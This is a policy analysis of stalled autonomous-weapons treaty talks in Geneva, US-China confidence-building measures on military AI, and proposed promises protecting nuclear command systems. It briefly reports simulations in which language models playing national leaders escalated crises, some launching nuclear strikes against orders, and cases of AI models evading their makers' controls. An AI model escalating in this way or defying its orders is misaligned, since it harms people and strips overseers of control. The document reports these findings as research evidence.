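The positions of nine major powers only partly match the idea that competition makes governments less willing to accept limits. If that idea is right, the states with the most to gain from autonomous weapons should be the most hostile to a treaty.

| State | Position on binding rules | Relevant weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Plans for large drone forces, air defenses with automatic modes |
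| Russia | Opposed | Drones in very large numbers, some possibly autonomous |
| Israel | Opposed | Harpy and Harop, AI for finding targets |
| India | Has called them premature | Israeli Harops, its own drone swarms |
| China | Favors a ban on use, narrowly defined | Large uncrewed submarines, jet drones, ground robots |
| Ukraine | Has not voted against the UN resolutions | AI-guided attack drones |
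| Britain | Has long said existing law is enough, but has not voted against the UN resolutions | Armed drones, with a stated policy of human control |
| France | Favors prohibiting some weapons and regulating others | Combat drones in development |
| Germany | Favors prohibiting some weapons and regulating others | AI-guided attack drones, some made for Ukraine |

The United States, Russia and Israel build autonomous weapons and reject binding rules. But Germany and France build them too. Ukraine, which has perhaps the strongest reason of any country to want autonomous drones, has not led the opposition in Geneva. In 2023 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine may see no need to object while Russia is doing so.

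Most of the states pressing hardest for a treaty have no comparable weapons to give up. Pakistan, a partial exception, operates armed drones, faces a stronger rival in India, and called in 2013 for a ban on autonomous weapons. A state in this position may want a limit because it expects to lose an arms race without one.

The timing mostly counts against the simple claim that an arms race causes states to oppose new rules. Russia rejected new rules in 2017, five years before its drone race with Ukraine intensified. The United States rejected binding rules under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Weapons that rivals fielded later cannot have caused this opposition, though Russia may already have worried in 2017 about falling behind the United States.

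France and Germany moved the other way. In 2017 they wanted a political declaration, but by 2022 they had joined a group of European states proposing to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Their own forces were becoming more interested in AI over the same period, but the proposed ban was narrow enough that both countries could support it without giving up the drones they wanted.

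Poland may be an example of the predicted effect. It voted for the UN resolution in 2023 but abstained in 2025, the same year it gave notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty. The danger from Russia could plausibly explain both decisions, but the abstention alone does not prove this, since the resolution had also changed.

### The reasons governments give

Russia and the United States have opposed a treaty mainly by arguing that existing law, which prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon, already covers autonomous weapons. Like other governments that reject a treaty, they rarely say that they want to beat a rival. Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a machine's choice of target, and they want a treaty to settle this.

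Some reporters and campaigners attribute the opposition to military ambition. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop such weapons. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, on the failed conference of 2021, notes that both were investing heavily in them. This explanation is probably right, but it is an inference from what the two countries are building. It also does not show that they want the weapons because of each other, since a country might want autonomous drones simply to lose fewer pilots.

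The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the US Congress, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in 2021, partly because it thought Russia and China would probably not keep their promises and saw no good way to verify whether they had. But the commission also believed that properly tested autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, so it might have opposed a ban even with a perfect inspection system.

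In the early years of the talks, India warned against rules that would widen the technology gap between states. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the 1964 freeze.

Turkey came closest to voicing the fear of inspections described earlier when it insisted in September 2026 that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The word "proprietary" suggests that Turkey was protecting its companies as well as its army. Turkey exports armed drones, and in 2021 UN investigators suggested that one Turkish model, the Kargu-2, might have attacked fighters in Libya without an operator. Nobody had proposed that inspectors examine source code, so Turkey was warning about future talks more than explaining why these ones failed.

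Verification seems to have had little effect on the November talks. By Løvold's account, delegates spent the last two days arguing over whether to negotiate, whether the result should be binding and whether it should prohibit anything. They never got to what inspectors would be allowed to see. The outcome is therefore much better evidence of whether Russia and the United States wanted a limit on autonomous weapons than of whether one could be verified.

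### Other explanations for the deadlock

**The consensus rule.** Among the states that voted yes or no in October, 97% supported negotiations. If the CCW decided by a two-thirds majority, Schialer's mandate would almost certainly have passed. The consensus rule explains how a few objectors could stop everyone else, but not why they objected. Once Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", any other objectors could stay silent. Turkey's statement shows that at least one more government opposed a treaty.

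The war in Ukraine made the procedural disputes much worse, since Russia was trying to silence criticism of it. But Russia and the United States had both resisted binding rules before the invasion. The United States also sided with the Europeans over observers and with Russia over the treaty, so its shared position with Russia on autonomous weapons did not depend on a broader alignment. The agenda dispute used up time and goodwill, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because delegates were bargaining over substance by Friday.

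The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against those of 2025 and 2026, after Trump returned to office. No other major power changed its position as sharply. The resolutions moved closer to negotiations each year, which may explain part of the change, and the Biden administration might not have supported the later ones either. But the Trump administration was also unusually hostile to international limits on AI in general, perhaps partly because it believed it was in a race with China. If so, the race affected the votes because a government that took it very seriously had been elected, rather than because of any particular Chinese weapon.

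States argued for years over what an autonomous weapon was, and governments that opposed rules could use the lack of a clear definition as an excuse. That excuse was weaker by September 2026, because all the parties had accepted a working definition. EJIL: Talk! expects the unresolved questions about the definition to return in any negotiation. They would matter most to countries with networked command systems, since a broad definition could require legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

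The evidence from Geneva supports a fairly modest version of the causal claim. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules before the recent competition in AI weapons, so the competition did not create their opposition. It probably made the opposition harder to shift, because both countries have since found more uses for the weapons and would now have more to give up. In November 2026, though, the US government was willing to agree with China in general terms on keeping people involved in military decisions, so it objects to binding rules, and perhaps to this forum, but not to every kind of restraint.

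### Taking the treaty elsewhere

After the conference, campaigners urged governments to stop waiting for consensus. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, asked frustrated states to move to "an assembly where their voices will be heard." Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had called for Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties.

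There are two main ways to do this. The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of willing governments could hold its own conference and invite everyone who accepted its aims, as Canada and Norway did for mines and cluster munitions. In either case, no single state could block the text.

The strongest argument for leaving the Geneva talks is that a treaty negotiated elsewhere could be specific. A majority of countries could prohibit machines that target people, define the human control that other weapons require, and set a deadline for finishing. The treaty would bind many of the countries that may buy autonomous weapons over the next decade, before their armies depend on them. If it also prohibited members from helping others build such weapons, it might restrict the supply of parts and software from companies based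 in member countries.

Tegmark adds that disarmament has succeeded before in times of high tension. Some Cold War treaties support this, but the rivals themselves took part in negotiating them.

The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and China and India probably would too. States near Russia might also refuse to join, for the same reason that five of them decided to leave the landmine treaty. The treaty would then influence the countries with the largest arsenals mainly through stigma, which is unlikely to make armies give up autonomous drones that prove effective.

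Fewer governments would leave the CCW talks than the 163 that voted for the October resolution. The resolution called on the CCW to negotiate, and a state could support it because the CCW includes the major powers. France, Germany and Britain have allies and defense industries to consider, and may not want a treaty that the United States rejects. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was still urging compromise, saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

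States could negotiate a strong treaty among themselves while still discussing a weaker instrument with the major powers in Geneva. The new mandate makes this harder to organize, since any government reluctant to negotiate outside the CCW can now say that the CCW should have until 2028. Løvold told Reuters that the draft under discussion that Friday looked designed to keep the talks trapped for years. Whether or not Russia and the United States intended it, a weak mandate may serve them better than a collapse of the talks, which would have given the majority a much clearer reason to go elsewhere.

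## What rivals can agree without inspections

In the week that the Geneva conference dropped the word "negotiate", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. They did not announce any way for either side to check the other's compliance. States have made several such agreements since 2023. These agreements are easier to reach than a treaty because they expose few secrets and restrict very little.

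### Statements of principle

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. American officials hoped to "define in far more granular detail" what counts as irresponsible behavior, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, testing should be rigorous, and forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

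Under the declaration, military AI should also be open to audit, but only by a state's own defense staff. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks stress this limit in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). A government can therefore endorse the declaration without exposing anything to a rival, but the rival can't tell whether the audits take place.

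A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same week. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and each summit has produced a non-binding document.

| Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
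| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The count for the US declaration comes from Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The reported number of A Coruña signatories has risen over time. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported 35 from the 85 countries at the summit. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported 40, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, so the early headlines exaggerated the drop since Seoul. The loss of both the United States and China is more serious. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and Pakistan signed.

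China refused the Seoul document mainly because of its language on human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Yet in November 2024, two months after that summit, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China may have accepted this statement because it was narrower. It mentioned only the decision itself, while the Seoul text covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would include software that sorts warnings of an attack. China may also have been more willing to make the promise to its main rival than to sign a text that others had drafted.

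The A Coruña document omits nuclear weapons, and neither power signed it. By RSIS's count, it includes only two of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission. The three it leaves out are a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but did not agree to start another until a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also encourages China to say little.

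Xi visited the White House in September 2026. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the American summary of the meeting announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese summary stated that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan considers these arrangements confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power.

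The U.S. and Chinese governments want to use the channel for serious incidents involving their own models, and they also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Much about the channel is still undecided, and neither government has publicly explained who would staff it or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A separate military group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to the Chinese defense ministry's account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

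The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. Describing it in a television interview that AsiaOne reported, Scott Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke of "no major military operation" starting without a human being. The second promise is much narrower. A drone that picks out and destroys one truck is making a military decision but not launching a major operation, so both countries could keep the second promise and still field as many autonomous weapons as they liked.

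### Notices, signals and rules for encounters

How much a rival could exploit a confidence-building measure depends on what information it gives away.

**Notification of tests.** An AI-controlled swarm taking off near a disputed island could look like the start of an attack. A notice sent the day before could give the time, the area and perhaps the type of vehicle without revealing anything about the software. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi proposed that China, Russia and the United States give one another similar notice of missile tests and space launches. They considered the objection that spies would learn when to watch, but thought the effect would be small because each country could already watch the others' tests or would soon be able to.

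This reply is weaker for drones because a ship that arrives in time could record a swarm's radio signals or see how the drones react to obstacles, which satellites might miss. States could limit the problem by announcing only tests held where a rival would see them anyway. Tests inside a computer need no notice, since nobody could mistake one for an attack.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

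**Signals of autonomous operation.** An uncrewed ship could show an agreed light or broadcast a code when software is steering it. A captain nearby would then know that a sudden turn might be a fault and not a threat. But a hostile captain could also use the signal to choose which ships to provoke to learn how their software reacts, and a state could switch it on before a deliberate ramming and blame the software. A signal meaning only "no crew aboard" would avoid most of these problems, since a rival can often see that for itself, but it would be less useful.

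Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to govern how unmanned systems behave when they meet. They model it on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how crews should behave when their ships and aircraft met. An agreement for uncrewed vessels might set minimum distances and define how an armed vessel should warn others before it fires. Each side could program its vessels however it liked, as long as they behaved as agreed.

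Such rules might cover incidents that have already happened. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. The United States said that a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023. Russia denied it, and the Pentagon released video from the drone. The victim of a violation at sea usually witnesses it, so neither side needs an inspector.

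Rivals can exploit predictable behavior, though. If an uncrewed ship always turns away when another vessel comes within 500 meters, two fishing boats could drive it out of a strait. The rules would therefore have to prohibit harassment as well as require the ship to keep its distance. A software update could also change a ship's behavior overnight, and the rival might not notice until the next encounter.

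### Hotlines and shared tests

An incident hotline would let a government explain, before the other side responded, that a drone had crossed a border because of a fault. The caller would have to admit that one of its systems had failed, and a rival who learned the circumstances could try to reproduce them. In most cases, the caller would only need to give the drone's position and say that nobody had ordered the flight, without explaining what went wrong.

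A hotline works only if the recipient answers the call and believes the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A government could also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. A hotline is therefore most useful when the caller can give information the other side can check, such as the position of a second drone with the same fault.

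Rivals can share their testing methods more safely than their test results. A military could explain that it tests target-recognition software in smoke, in snow and against decoys without revealing how the software performed. Disclosing the failures would give a rival a list of weaknesses to exploit. Even a list of methods can reveal something, because a missing test suggests that the software is unprepared for that condition.

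Rivals could also run the same test and keep their results to themselves. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear attacks. In a later experiment, some newer models launched nuclear strikes against orders. The United States and China could each use a simulation like this to find out whether their own planning software is dangerous, and neither would learn about the other's. But a state that fixed its software would have no way to prove it, and a state that did nothing could claim to have fixed its own.

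REAIM (2026) recommends several of these measures, including crisis communication, joint exercises and sharing information on how states review risks. But it limits the information sharing and the proposed visits to facilities to what is "consistent with national security". That condition makes the text easy to sign and lets each government decide how much to share.

### A promise not to attack nuclear command

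States could also promise not to attack certain AI systems, starting with those that detect missile launches or carry nuclear orders. Suppose China finds an intruder in its early-warning software during a crisis over Taiwan. It may fear that the United States is blinding it before a strike, and that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. The United States would then be in danger even if it had only been spying. Bugos (2023) notes in *Arms Control Tomorrow* that detecting a cyberattacker reveals little or nothing about what the attacker intends.

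A state gains little from attacking such systems unless it is planning to strike first, and a misunderstanding could destroy both countries. This makes the promise attractive to both sides even while they compete in everything else. They could keep it and still sabotage ordinary AI projects, as some proposals for deterrence require.

The hard part is deciding which systems the promise covers. Acton and colleagues describe command and communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An army would want to disable a network that directs conventional missiles, and its enemy could protect the network by connecting it to nuclear command. A published list of protected systems would be clearer, but it would also be a list of targets for a state that meant to break the promise. The safest promise would probably cover only systems whose main job is nuclear warning or launch, and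 each side would have to keep these separate from its other networks.

It also matters whether the promise prohibits spying. Suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that a rival enters the warning system to spy and a 5% chance that it enters to prepare sabotage. These numbers are invented, and each intruder has only one purpose. If the defender finds an intruder, the chance that it came for sabotage is

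5 / (50 + 5) ≈ 9%

Now suppose a promise stops four-fifths of the spying but none of the sabotage. The chance becomes

5 / (10 + 5) ≈ 33%

Under a full ban, there are far fewer intrusions, but each one is more alarming. A promise that permitted spying would avoid this effect, but the defender still couldn't tell a spy from a saboteur. The full ban looks better on balance because the total number of alarms falls from 55 to 15 in every 100 years, though it would also need a hotline.

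### What cyber norms suggest

Breaches would be hard to attribute. An intruder can work through computers in a third country or copy another state's methods. Russia, for example, might attack an American system in a way that looked Chinese. AI also makes attacks harder to detect. If poisoned data causes a system to miss a target, the miss may look like an ordinary mistake, and the victim might not know that anyone had attacked it.

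Promises between enemies depend heavily on reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A state that can't tell who broke an agreement can't threaten to respond in kind, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

Cyber agreements have a mixed record. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until 2020. Since 2023, American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of establishing access to US power and water networks, which China denies.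 Access alone does no damage, so even if the accusation is true, China could argue that it has kept to the 2015 norm.

The more encouraging case is Xi's promise to Barack Obama in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies observed a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions around that time, but it had begun about a year earlier, perhaps because of American criminal charges or changes inside the Chinese military. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

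A promise about nuclear command would have an advantage over both in that states' own fear would help enforce it. Tampering with nuclear warnings risks nuclear war, whereas breaking into a power company risks sanctions. That fear exists without a promise, but a promise would draw a clearer line and give political leaders a reason to ask what their own intelligence agencies are doing.

### Has support grown or shrunk?

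Support for international statements on military AI shrank between 2024 and early 2026. The working groups under the US political declaration stopped meeting after Trump took office, according to Just Security. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" that would constrain its forces. That year all the nuclear-armed states opposed or abstained on a separate resolution about AI in nuclear command.

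Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, blames the ambition of the great powers and argues that smaller countries should keep a code of conduct ready until those powers see its value. The evidence only partly supports that view. As with the UN votes on autonomous weapons, the American reversal followed a change of government. RSIS also attributes the weaker support at A Coruña partly to tension between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland. The change of government and the tension with Europe could explain these shifts without a race in military AI.

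During 2026 the United States became somewhat more cautious. A presidential memorandum in June required "rigorous" testing of AI for national security but also ordered faster adoption. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the change partly to cases of AI models evading their makers' controls and to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Chinese companies might soon match. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding followed within six months.

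In this case, competition seems to have created some demand for an agreement. Rapid progress made AI more frightening, and China's progress made it the country Washington most needed to talk to. But the two governments asked only for communication and a general promise, and accepted no limit on what they could build. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". On Monday of that week, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

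### First steps or substitutes?

Supporters of these measures see them as preparation for limits. Bugos thinks states could adopt hotlines, shared definitions and notifications within five years, then build on them to reach formal agreements, which may take ten years or more. Acton and colleagues make a similar case for political promises that could later become treaties. Before inspectors can check a limit on autonomous ships, both sides need to agree on what counts as an autonomous ship and how such ships normally behave. Years of notifications and encounters would provide much of that information.

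Cold War history supports this view less than it seems to. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline two months before the 1963 test ban, but they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before SALT I, and their agreement to notify each other of missile launches came five months after the INF Treaty. This mixed order suggests that governments were often ready for such measures and for arms limits at the same time.

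Critics fear that a declaration with few demands reduces the pressure to negotiate a stricter treaty. The voluntary code of conduct that the United States proposed in Geneva in 2021 looked like an example. Diplomats also have limited time, and Just Security expects that if the General Assembly opened treaty talks on autonomous weapons, states would be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general.

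The declarations probably did little to replace a treaty for the United States and Russia. Both opposed a treaty before these declarations existed, so there would most likely have been no treaty without them either. The danger is greater for undecided countries, because a government that wants to please both Washington and its own campaigners can sign a statement on responsible use and avoid deciding whether to support a treaty.

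Whether a measure is specific matters more than whether it is called a first step. A rule that uncrewed ships must stay 500 meters apart prevents some collisions even if no treaty follows, and each side can see whether the other obeys it. A promise to keep humans involved in "major" operations has no definite effect until the two governments agree on what it means. Specific measures can also outlast the arms limits they accompany. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to notify the United States of missile launches.
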